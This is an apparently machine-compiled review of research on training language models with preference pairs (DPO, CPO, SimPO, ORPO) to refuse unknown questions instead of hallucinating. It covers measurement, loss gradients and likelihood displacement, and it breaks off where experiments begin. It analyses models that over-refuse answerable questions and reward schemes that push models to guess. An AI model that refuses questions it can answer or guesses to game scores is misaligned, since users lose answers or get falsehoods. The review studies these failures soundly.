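# Training language models on unknown or hallucinated answers as rejected samples: does preference optimisation reduce hallucination?

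## Background: unknown questions, preference pairs and how hallucination is measured

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of responses. Each preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response, which the training makes more likely, and a rejected response, which it makes less likely relative to the chosen one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is one version, and CPO, SimPO and ORPO are later variants with different formulas. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the given input does not support. Using hallucinations as the rejected responses might teach the model to hallucinate less.

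A model may give fewer wrong answers because it refuses more questions, because it answers more of them correctly, or because it has become better at telling the questions it can answer from those it cannot, an ability called discrimination. A count of wrong answers does not distinguish between these causes, and a model that refuses every question gives no wrong answers.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

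Before preference optimisation, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce target responses written by people or other models. Some of these responses contain facts that the model did not learn from its original training text. A common conjecture was that training on such responses teaches a model to state things it has no grounds for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded a company. They kept the training set the same size, varied the share of facts unknown to the model, and tested it on separate questions. When trained only on unknown facts, the model answered 37.5% of the test questions correctly if training stopped at its best point, and 25.8% after 50 passes over the data. Over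 the same period, accuracy on the facts it had known most securely fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy fell late in training because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones.

As a remedy, Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the targets for unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set that was half unknown facts. Accuracy on the questions that the model still answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it answered only 58.7% of all questions. Multiplying the two gives about 36% of all questions answered correctly, down from 43%. They left DPO and similar methods to future work.

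Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions with the kind of response it saw in its unfamiliar training examples. This could explain why relabelling would work on questions that the model has never seen. They trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on trivia questions. The first was trained only on true answers, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it refused more often as familiarity fell. The third had the same number of "I don't know" targets, scattered at random over the questions, and its refusals did not depend on familiarity, so selective refusal depended on which questions had those targets.

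The same group then tested reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high score from a separate reward model, on biographies. The share of true facts was 0.47 after SFT, 0.53 after reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, and 0.64 with a reward model that did not overrate unfamiliar claims.

A later study, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that the model picks up a habit of guessing. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the 2024 result on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with a drop of about 15 percentage points on facts the models had known. They then taught models made-up facts about made-up entities. When the entities had realistic names, forgetting grew with the number of facts, but when the names were random strings, there was almost no forgetting, even at a million facts. A habit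 of guessing should have formed in both cases, so Kaplan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to interference between similar facts inside the model. Penalising drift from the model's earlier outputs reduced the drop to about 2 points.

The two explanations cover different errors, so they can both be true. Interference explains why a model loses facts, and Kang's fallback effect explains how it behaves on questions it could never answer. Both give a reason to use unfamiliar answers as rejected samples instead of targets, so that the model is no longer trained to reproduce them.

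### Labelling questions by repeated sampling

Researchers estimate whether a model knows the answer to a question by asking it several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and checking each response against a reference answer. The share of correct responses is the model's expected accuracy on that question. The question counts as known if this accuracy is at or above a chosen level, called the knowledge threshold, and as unknown otherwise.

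*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about the name of a dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings*. The model answers Gimli in three of ten samples, so its expected accuracy is 0.3. The question counts as known if the threshold is 0.3 and unknown if it is 0.5.

The threshold for calling a question known varies widely between papers. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, draw ten samples and by default call a question known only if all ten are correct. Gekhman and colleagues collect 170 answers from ten different prompts and call a question unknown only if every answer is wrong. Nine correct answers in ten therefore leave a question unknown under Cheng's rule, while one in 170 is enough to make it known under Gekhman's. Results on "unknown questions" from two papers may therefore concern quite different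 questions.

Whether a question is labelled as known or unknown also depends on the model. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, about 45% of the test questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia collection, count as known for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and the share is higher for larger versions of Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues also trained the 7B model on labels made for other models. After SFT on its own labels, it either answered correctly or rightly refused 74.75% of the questions, compared with about 69% using labels made for Mistral's 7B model and about 62% using labels made for Baichuan's. Refusals of questions that Llama could have answered rose from 19% of all questions to 28% and 36%, respectively. Part of this loss was due to the many "I don't know" targets in the borrowed sets, which made the model more cautious in general, rather than to the mismatch between models.

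Whether a question is labelled unknown depends on how the model is run, even for a single model. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model internally ranks the right answer perfectly but is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering lets models correctly answer simple factual questions that they effectively cannot answer otherwise. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has stored but fails to recall directly, and only 5–15% of facts it has not stored. A label based on answers given without reasoning may therefore mark a question as unknown when the same model could answer it after reasoning, and a preference pair built on that label would teach the model to refuse the question.

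### Four kinds of preference pair

Researchers can use these labels to build several kinds of preference pair. The examples below are invented and concern a fictional town, Halvorsby, whose first library opened in 1907.

| Pair | Question, and how the model does on it | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal pair | When did Halvorsby's first library open? (0 of 10 correct) | I don't know. | 1923 |
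| Answer pair | What is the capital of Norway? (10 of 10 correct) | Oslo | I don't know. |
| Factuality pair | Who was Marie Curie? | A scientist who won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. | A scientist who won two Nobel Prizes in physics. |
| Pair that rejects a true but unfamiliar answer | When did Halvorsby's first library open? (0 of 10 correct) | I don't know. | 1907 |

Refusal pairs alone do not discourage a model from refusing every question, because "I don't know" is the preferred response in each pair. Adding answer pairs counteracts this. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) sorts sampled responses into correct answers, refusals and wrong answers, then chooses which two to compare based on whether the question is within the model's knowledge. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes a contest entry that also used both kinds of pair in DPO. The contest awarded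 one point for a correct answer and deducted one for a wrong answer.

In a factuality pair, both responses try to answer the question, and the more accurate one is preferred. Neither is a refusal, so if the training works, the likely result is more accurate answers, or shorter ones that leave out doubtful details.

The pairs in the last row of the table train the model against a true statement, which seems perverse. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025), a method for systems that answer from retrieved documents, includes such pairs for questions that neither the model's memory nor the documents can answer. A correct answer to one of these questions is a lucky guess, and rewarding it might encourage speculation. The drawback is that the training works against a fact the model might otherwise have learned. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by using only incorrect samples as the rejected responses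 to unknown questions.

### Four outcomes and the truthful rate

When a trained model meets a test question it either answers or refuses, which gives four outcomes:

- a correct answer;
- a justified refusal, where the question was unknown to the model;
- a false refusal, where the model could have answered correctly;
- a wrong answer.

The truthful rate, part of this scheme from Cheng and colleagues, is the share of all questions that end in a correct answer or a justified refusal. It penalises false refusals as well as errors, but it depends heavily on the mix of questions. By the ten-out-of-ten rule, 75.35% of the items in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, are unknown to Llama 2 7B. A model that refused every question would therefore score 75.35%, while the best trained model in that study reached 72.30%.

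A strict threshold also makes cautious models look better than they are. Suppose a model gets a question right nine times in ten. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, refusing that question counts as justified and answering it correctly counts too, so only a wrong answer is scored against the model. Cheng and colleagues found that the truthful rate rises with the threshold and take this as a sign that the model separates known from unknown questions better, but some of the rise may come from the scoring.

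A hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, 400 known and 600 unknown, shows how much the truthful rate and discrimination can differ. For simplicity, whenever a model answers, it gets known questions right and unknown ones wrong.

| | Model before training | Model that refuses more | Model that discriminates better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions refused | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Known questions refused | 10% | 70% | 5% |
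| Correct answers | 360 | 120 | 380 |
| Justified refusals | 180 | 540 | 360 |
| False refusals | 40 | 280 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 420 | 60 | 240 |
| Truthful rate | 54% | 66% | 74% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46% | 67% | 61% |
| Gap between the two refusal rates | 20 points | 20 points | 55 points |

The truthful rate of the model in the middle column has risen 12 points, and it gives far fewer wrong answers. But the gap between its refusal rates is unchanged, and it has lost two thirds of its correct answers. Accuracy on answered questions is even more misleading, since it ranks this model above the one that discriminates much better.

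Several measures are meant to isolate discrimination. Yang and colleagues score prudence, roughly how often a model refuses questions it can't answer, separately from over-conservativeness, how often it now refuses questions it used to get right. Another measure, d′, comes from signal detection theory. It converts each refusal rate to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference: d′ = z(refusal rate on unknown questions) − z(refusal rate on known ones). The first two models in the table have a d′ of 0.76, and the third has 1.90.

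*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies d′ to models that act through tools and must sometimes decline to act. From one generation of DeepSeek's models to the next, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the overall tendency shifted clearly towards acting. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78. So tendency and discrimination can change separately in real models, as they do in the table.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between how likely a model is to refuse a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. To estimate it, they run the test once with refusal allowed, then make the model answer the questions it refused. They tested five models with four system prompts that urged more or less caution. Refusal rates varied more across prompts than the index did, with standard deviations averaging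 39% and 9% of the mean, respectively. Accuracy on answered questions still rose with caution. The index was less steady for Gemma 3 12B than for the other models. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it does not show whether training can raise the index.

### Measuring longer answers

A biography is rarely all true or all false, so the four outcomes fit it badly. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced, splits a response into short statements of one fact each and checks each against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. If a response *y* contains the set of facts *A*, its score is

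f(y) = (number of facts in *A* that the source supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

A model's FActScore is its average score over all the prompts it responds to. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the older InstructGPT scored 42.5%.

FActScore excludes refusals from its average and doesn't penalise omissions. A biography with twelve facts, eight of them true, scores 67%. Cutting it to four true facts raises the score to 100% but removes half of the true information. Min and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their test, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%, which they think helped ChatGPT's score. A higher FActScore after preference training should therefore be reported with the number of true facts.

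### Why scoring can reward a guess

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, use none of these measures. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps hallucination persist. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a target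 of 0.5 and nine points at a target of 0.9.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the argument, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first.

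Under such grading, refusing necessarily scores worse on average than guessing. It is harder to say how much of the hallucination in released models comes from developers optimising for these scores, and the benchmark survey does not measure it. There is direct evidence, though, that training with such rewards encourages guessing. Kang and colleagues gave a model +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when abstaining scored 0. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards based only on whether an answer is correct suppress abstention entirely. Fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error can fail in the opposite direction. Most attempts early in training are wrong, so abstaining is the quickest way to a better score, and the model may end up abstaining on every question.

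## What each training objective does to a rejected answer

DPO, CPO, SimPO and ORPO can all train on the same preference pairs, but they differ in how strongly each pair affects the model and when that effect fades. CPO and ORPO also train the model directly to produce the chosen response, which matters a lot when that response is "I don't know".

### The four losses

Let P(y) be the probability that the model gives response y to a prompt. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the words or word pieces that the model produces one at a time. With c for the chosen response and r for the rejected one, the gap between them is

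G = log P(c) − log P(r),

which is positive when the model is more likely to give the chosen response. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training reduces a loss by moving the model's parameters against the loss's gradient, and ∇ stands for the direction that raises a quantity fastest. The steps below are negative gradients, so a plus sign means that training raises something.

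**DPO.** Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a standard reinforcement learning objective, which maximises a reward but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model. They showed that the ideal solution ties each response's reward to β · log(P(y)/P_ref(y)), where P_ref is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training can therefore work on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. If G₀ is the gap in the reference model, the loss and the step are

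loss = −log σ(β(G − G₀))

step = β · σ(β(G₀ − G)) · [∇log P(c) − ∇log P(r)].

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(β(G₀ − G)) weights the pair. It starts at 0.5, because the model starts as a copy of the reference, and shrinks as the model's gap grows beyond the reference's. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, a version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the penalty for leaving the reference holds only at the ideal solution and does not constrain the model while it trains towards that solution.

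**CPO.** Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, wanted to avoid keeping two models in memory. They replaced the reference with a uniform one that gives every response the same probability, so G₀ disappears, and they added a likelihood term for the chosen response:

loss = −log σ(βG) − log P(c)

step = β · σ(−βG) · [∇log P(c) − ∇log P(r)] + ∇log P(c).

The weight now depends only on which response the model prefers. The last term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. Its weight does not fade, so it keeps training the model on that response even after the model has learned to prefer it to the rejected one. Xu and colleagues prove that their preference term is an upper bound on a DPO loss, up to a constant, but the reference in that proof is an ideal model that already matches the preferred data. The proof therefore does not show that CPO approximates DPO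 with its usual reference, the model after SFT. They designed CPO for translation, where the rejected response was often a good translation with a small flaw rather than a false statement.

**SimPO.** Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also dropped the reference, and they replaced the total log-probability of a response with its average per token. For a response of n tokens, let p(y) = P(y)^(1/n), the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and let g = log p(c) − log p(r). Then

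loss = −log σ(βg − γ)

step = β · σ(γ − βg) · [∇log p(c) − ∇log p(r)].

The margin γ is a positive constant. The weight on a pair falls to 0.5 only once the average gap reaches γ/β, so training keeps separating responses the model already ranks correctly. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows that β also determines which pairs stop contributing to training. Leaving γ aside, a pair with an average gap of 0.5 still has a noticeable gradient at a β of 5 but almost none at 10.

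**ORPO.** Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combined SFT and preference training in one stage. In a pilot experiment they had fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone and seen the probability of the rejected responses rise as well, since the two kinds of text had much in common. Their loss adds a penalty based on odds, where odds(y) = p(y)/(1 − p(y)) and p is again the per-token average:

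loss = −log p(c) − λ · log σ(log odds(c) − log odds(r))

step = ∇log p(c) + λ · w · [∇log p(c)/(1 − p(c)) − ∇log p(r)/(1 − p(r))],

with w = odds(r)/(odds(c) + odds(r)). The constant λ is small, between 0.1 and 0.25 in their main runs, so most of the training signal is SFT on the chosen response.

The odds introduce the factor 1/(1 − p) into the gradient. This factor rises with the response's likelihood, from 1.1 at a p of 0.1 to 10 at a p of 0.9, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low. The factor alone would make ORPO act most strongly on rejected answers that the model gives with confidence, but the effect is smaller than a factor of ten suggests. A model computes token probabilities from raw scores called logits. For a one-token answer, the log-probability changes with the answer's own logit at a rate of 1 − p, which cancels the factor.

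### A worked example

Suppose a question has four possible outcomes: the correct answer with probability 0.20, a wrong answer B with 0.30, a refusal with 0.10, and other wrong answers with a combined 0.40. The preference pair for this question has the refusal as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. If each outcome is a single token, G is the difference between their logits. The preference term in DPO or CPO then raises the refusal's logit, lowers B's by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged.

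Raising a logit by one unit multiplies that outcome's share by e, about 2.72, and lowering it by one unit divides the share by e. The shares become 0.20, 0.11, 0.27 and 0.40, and dividing each by their total, 0.98, gives the new probabilities. The table also shows a larger step, a step with a likelihood term (simplified here as one extra unit on the refusal's logit), and a factuality pair with the correct answer chosen and B rejected.

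| Outcome | Before | Refusal pair, one unit | Refusal pair, two units | Refusal pair, one unit plus likelihood term | Factuality pair, one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| Other wrong answers | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Share of attempted answers that are correct | 22% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 52% |

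One unit of refusal training lowers the probability of a wrong answer from 0.70 to 0.52, and almost all of the difference goes to refusals. The correct answer gains less than half a percentage point, and the other wrong answers gain slightly. A second unit moves probability from the correct answer to refusals too. Accuracy on attempted answers rises throughout, but only because B becomes less likely. The other wrong answers remain exactly twice as likely as the correct one in every refusal column, so the model gets no better at choosing between them.

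The factuality pair raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.47 and makes refusals slightly rarer. This gain applies only to the question in the pair, because training a model on the opening date of one town's library does not teach it the date for another town's.

SimPO departs from this pattern when the two responses differ in length. Suppose the refusal has four tokens, the last three of which are certain once the first has appeared, and each answer has one token. SimPO's per-token average divides the refusal's gradient by four and leaves B's unchanged. The step then mainly lowers B, and much of B's probability goes to whatever was already likely. If there are four other wrong answers with probability 0.10 each, a step of comparable size leaves the correct answer at about 0.25, B at 0.15, the refusal at 0.15 and the other wrong answers at 0.46 in total. The refusal gains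 5 percentage points, compared with 18 under the plain preference term.

Averaging can also make a refusal score higher than a more likely wrong answer. A four-token refusal with a total probability of 0.02 has an average log-probability of −0.98, while a one-token wrong answer with a probability of 0.30 has −1.20. SimPO therefore scores the refusal higher, although the model is 15 times as likely to give the wrong answer. If the refusal were short and the answers longer, averaging would favour the answers instead. SimPO's effect on refusals therefore depends partly on their wording in the dataset.

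### Why DPO may stop early

DPO's weight depends on how far the model has improved on its reference, and a model can improve a great deal while still preferring the wrong answer. Suppose the reference favours the wrong answer by 4, so that G₀ = −4 and the wrong answer is about 55 times as likely as the chosen response. After some training the model favours it by 2, which is still about seven times as likely. With β = 1, the weights are

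DPO: σ(−(−2 + 4)) = σ(−2) ≈ 0.12

reference-free loss: σ(−(−2)) = σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

By the time the two responses are equally likely, DPO's weight is below 0.02, while the reference-free weight is still 0.5.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. They call a pair pessimistic when the reference prefers the rejected response. In UltraFeedback, a large set of general chat preferences, about 45% of pairs were pessimistic even when the reference was a model already trained with SimPO. Meng and colleagues had earlier found, consistent with this, that after DPO only about half of the training pairs had a chosen response with a higher average likelihood than the rejected one.

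Refusal pairs are probably pessimistic far more often than ordinary chat pairs. The rejected response is usually a wrong answer that the model itself produced, so the reference model gives it a fairly high probability, whereas a model that has never learned to refuse gives "I don't know" a low one. If training raises the probability of a refusal from 0.001 to 0.02, its log-probability rises by about 3. DPO's loss counts this as large progress, even though the model still almost never refuses.

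How much this matters in practice depends on β. Yuan and colleagues chose β for DPO from 0.01 and 0.1. With β = 0.1 instead of 1, the weight in the example above rises from 0.12 to 0.45, and it is still 0.40 when the two responses are equally likely. Early stopping is therefore a small problem for short answers at low β, but it grows for long responses, where the gap in total log-probability can reach dozens of units.

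As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues propose HyPO, which replaces G₀ with zero whenever it is negative. Pessimistic pairs then get the reference-free weight, and the other pairs keep DPO's. In tests of general chat quality on Llama 3 8B, the share of test pairs that the model ranked correctly by likelihood rose from 55.9% under DPO to 60.4% under HyPO, and HyPO's responses beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. Yuan and colleagues also warn that HyPO may amplify the mistake when a label is wrong and the reference is right. Refusal pairs carry this risk because the model does know the answers to some questions labelled unknown. If a pair rejects a true but unfamiliar answer, DPO's early stopping would help protect that fact.

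Removing the reference model also removes a constraint on how far the trained model drifts from its starting point. Meng and colleagues argue that a small learning rate and varied data keep SimPO's models close to where they started, but *ECHO* (2026) reports a run that moved much further. As SimPO training went on, the new model's responses became less likely under the original SFT model. Their negative log-likelihood per token rose from 1.35 to 3.86, which means the typical token probability fell from about 0.26 to 0.02.

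### Where the removed probability can go

In the worked example, training changes only two logits. In a real model, all responses share the same parameters and most have many tokens, so training can shift probability to responses that are neither the chosen nor the rejected one.

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes one way this happens, called the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of a rejected token reduces its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternative rises most. In DPO, the chosen and rejected responses have opposite effects on all other tokens, and these cancel while the two responses share the same preceding text, but not after the first token on which they differ.

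The effect is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely. For example, a model might assign probability 0.60 to a wrong answer C, 0.25 to the correct answer, 0.14 to a refusal and 0.01 to a rejected answer B. One unit-sized step that only lowers B raises C to about 0.69 and reduces the correct answer to about 0.20 and the refusal to about 0.10. Because B started at 0.01, most of C's gain came from the correct answer and the refusal.

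Ren and Sutherland tracked this in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on responses from other sources. The probability fell for every kind of response they followed, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones. It rose for the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position, whose log-probability went from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. That sequence is not necessarily a good answer, and its rise may explain why models start repeating phrases after long DPO training.

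To test the explanation, they first ran SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. This made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its responses to those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. The obvious lesson for hallucination training is to use wrong answers that the model really gives. A theorem in *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) supports this. If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the best rejected responses for DPO are also ones the reference model produces, weighted towards those the target model should avoid. The theorem's assumption doesn't hold when the chosen response is a fixed refusal that the reference model never gives.

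On-policy wrong answers reduce squeezing only temporarily. Training makes the rejected response less likely, so squeezing intensifies in the later stages of DPO, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the same effect in vision-language models when the rejected response is an "easy negative", and attributes it to pushing that response down with too little restraint rather than to preference training itself. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

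Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied a related result, likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely even as the loss improves. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. Training OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability moved to harmless variants such as "yes".

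Razin and colleagues attribute this to how a model computes logits, which is by comparing its hidden state, an internal vector, with a stored vector for each token. Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between those two tokens' stored vectors. Because the two vectors are similar, what they share mostly cancels, and the remaining difference can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. For longer responses, they derive a similarity score, CHES, from the hidden states of the two responses. Across subsets of ordinary preference data, a higher score went with a larger fall in the chosen response's probability.

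They then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. Adding an SFT term prevented this drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusals more than the SFT term did.

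Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores than pairs of two similar responses. This suggests that pairs contrasting "I don't know" with a definite answer are less risky than factuality pairs, where two biographies may differ in a single date. This is an extrapolation, because Razin and colleagues used unsafe requests and general chat data, not questions that a model can't answer.

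Later work has mostly tried to limit displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) compares DPO with an alternative loss, SquaredPO, on a summarisation dataset. Among chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass over the data, the probability fell again in the second pass for 99.99% under DPO and 10.91% under SquaredPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) proposes a bounded version of DPO that limits the influence of the rejected response and guarantees a minimum probability for the chosen one.

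The likelihood terms in CPO and ORPO offer similar protection. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an SFT term on the chosen response largely suppressed the decline in that response's likelihood, though the study did not test the same loss without the term. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports a theoretical guarantee for DPO with an SFT term that plain DPO lacks: the trained model can compete with any model whose responses the data cover well. The guarantee assumes access to a base model that resembles the source of the data, an assumption that often fails when the responses come from another company's model.

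Displacement can be harmless, but it matters most where few responses are acceptable. For this reason, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to DPO's tendency to weaken mathematics and reasoning. Factual questions resemble mathematics problems in this respect, because they usually have one right answer that can be worded in only a few ways.

### What the losses leave out

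Each of the four losses is calculated from the probabilities of two responses, their lengths, a few constants and, in DPO, the reference model's probabilities. None has a term for whether the model knows the answer. That information enters only through the dataset, whose builders label "I don't know" as the chosen response to some questions and the rejected response to others. A new question has no such label, so the model's response depends on how its training on other questions generalises.

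Ren and Sutherland give a formula for this. To a first approximation, one training step on question x changes the log-probabilities of the responses to another question x′ by

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · S(x),

where η is the learning rate, A depends on the model's current probabilities at x′, K measures how similar the model's internal processing of the two questions is, and S is the signal from the loss. The choice of objective directly changes only S. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to over-refusal, to analyse how training on one prompt alters the response to another.

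A simplified calculation shows what follows. Suppose two known questions have a similarity of 1, as do two unknown ones, while a known and an unknown question have a similarity of s. The training set has equal numbers of refusal pairs, with weight R, and answer pairs, with weight A. The push towards refusing is then R − sA on a new unknown question and sR − A on a new known one, which gives

difference between the two = (1 − s)(R + A)

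average of the two = (1 + s)(R − A)/2.

The difference improves discrimination, and the average is the change in the general tendency to refuse. If the model processes known and unknown questions alike, s is 1 and the difference is zero, whatever the weights. The table uses s = 0.8, β = 1, and a reference model that prefers the wrong answer by 4 in refusal pairs and the correct answer by 4 in answer pairs. It covers only the first step of training and omits the likelihood terms.

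| Training | R | A | Push on unknown questions | Push on known questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, both kinds of pair | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reference-free loss, both kinds of pair | 0.98 | 0.02 | +0.97 | +0.77 | 0.20 |
| DPO, refusal pairs only | 0.50 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0.10 |

DPO and the reference-free loss separate known from unknown questions equally well at this point, but the reference-free loss also pushes the model towards refusing everything. This happens because the model already answers the questions it knows, so the pairs that favour answering have almost no weight. They gain weight once the model becomes less likely to answer those questions, and the imbalance then shrinks, possibly after a period of many false refusals.

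Some evidence supports the main assumption, that models process the two kinds of question differently. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) cites several studies in which a model's internal activations carried information about whether its own statements were true. Kang and colleagues came closest to testing the argument when they assigned the "I don't know" targets at random and found that selective refusal disappeared. That experiment used SFT, and the papers that introduced DPO, CPO, SimPO and ORPO contain no equivalent test, so for these objectives the argument remains an inference from the formulas.

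A model can get better at separating known from unknown questions without learning anything new about its own knowledge. Suppose its top answer has a probability of 0.90 on a known question and 0.10 on an unknown one, a refusal has 0.02 on both, and the model always gives its most likely response. Raising the refusal's logit by two units on both questions multiplies its weight by 7.4, to about 0.15 before renormalising. The model now refuses the unknown question and still answers the known one. Raising the logit by four units instead makes it refuse both. The spread of the model's answers already contained the useful information, and training only moved the threshold for refusing. This cannot help with a misconception that the model holds confidently, because the probabilities look just like those of a known answer.

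*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) makes a stronger claim about confidence. It derives SimPO's gradient and concludes that the margin drives logits towards their extremes whether or not the response is factually grounded. Nothing in the formula depends on truth, but the derivation does not fully support the claim about extremes, because the weight shrinks quickly once the gap is well past γ/β. Whether real training reaches those extremes would have to be measured.

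Taken together, the formulas suggest the following for a dataset with both refusal and answer pairs, and for one with factuality pairs.

| Objective | Refusal and answer pairs | Factuality pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | The smallest rise in refusals, especially at high β; some unknown questions still get answers | The wrong answer may remain more likely than the correct one; similar responses risk displacement |
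| CPO | A large rise in refusals, including false ones if refusal pairs are in the majority, because the likelihood term continues to act | Protection against displacement, but also SFT on any unfamiliar facts in the chosen answer |
| SimPO | A rise that depends on the relative length of refusals and answers; more drift | A continued push after the model ranks the pair correctly; no direct protection for the chosen answer |
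| ORPO | Close to SFT on the chosen responses, so the ratio of refusal to answer pairs matters most | As for CPO, with a weak penalty on the rejected answer when λ is small |

If the argument is right, changing the objective while keeping the pairs fixed should alter the overall refusal rate more than d′. Experiments on vision-language models that compare refusal rates by objective can test whether the refusal rate changes. Better discrimination on new questions would be strong evidence against the argument if researchers had assigned the refusal and answer pairs to questions at random. An objective with a consistently higher d′ at the same refusal rate would be weaker evidence against it, since more training on the same internal differences could also raise d′.

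## Experiments that teach text models to refuse unknown questions

Most experiments that train text models on refusal pairs use DPO, usually after SFT with "I don't know" targets. They show that a model can learn to refuse many questions it can't answer. It is harder to tell whether DPO makes refusals more selective than SFT does or only less frequent, because papers do not always report refusal rates for both the questions the model can answer and those it can't.

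### DPO and SFT on trivia questions

Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B chat version of Llama 2 on about 79,000 TriviaQA questions, which they labelled by the ten-out-of-ten rule. Every refusal used the same fixed sentence. Training then had three steps:

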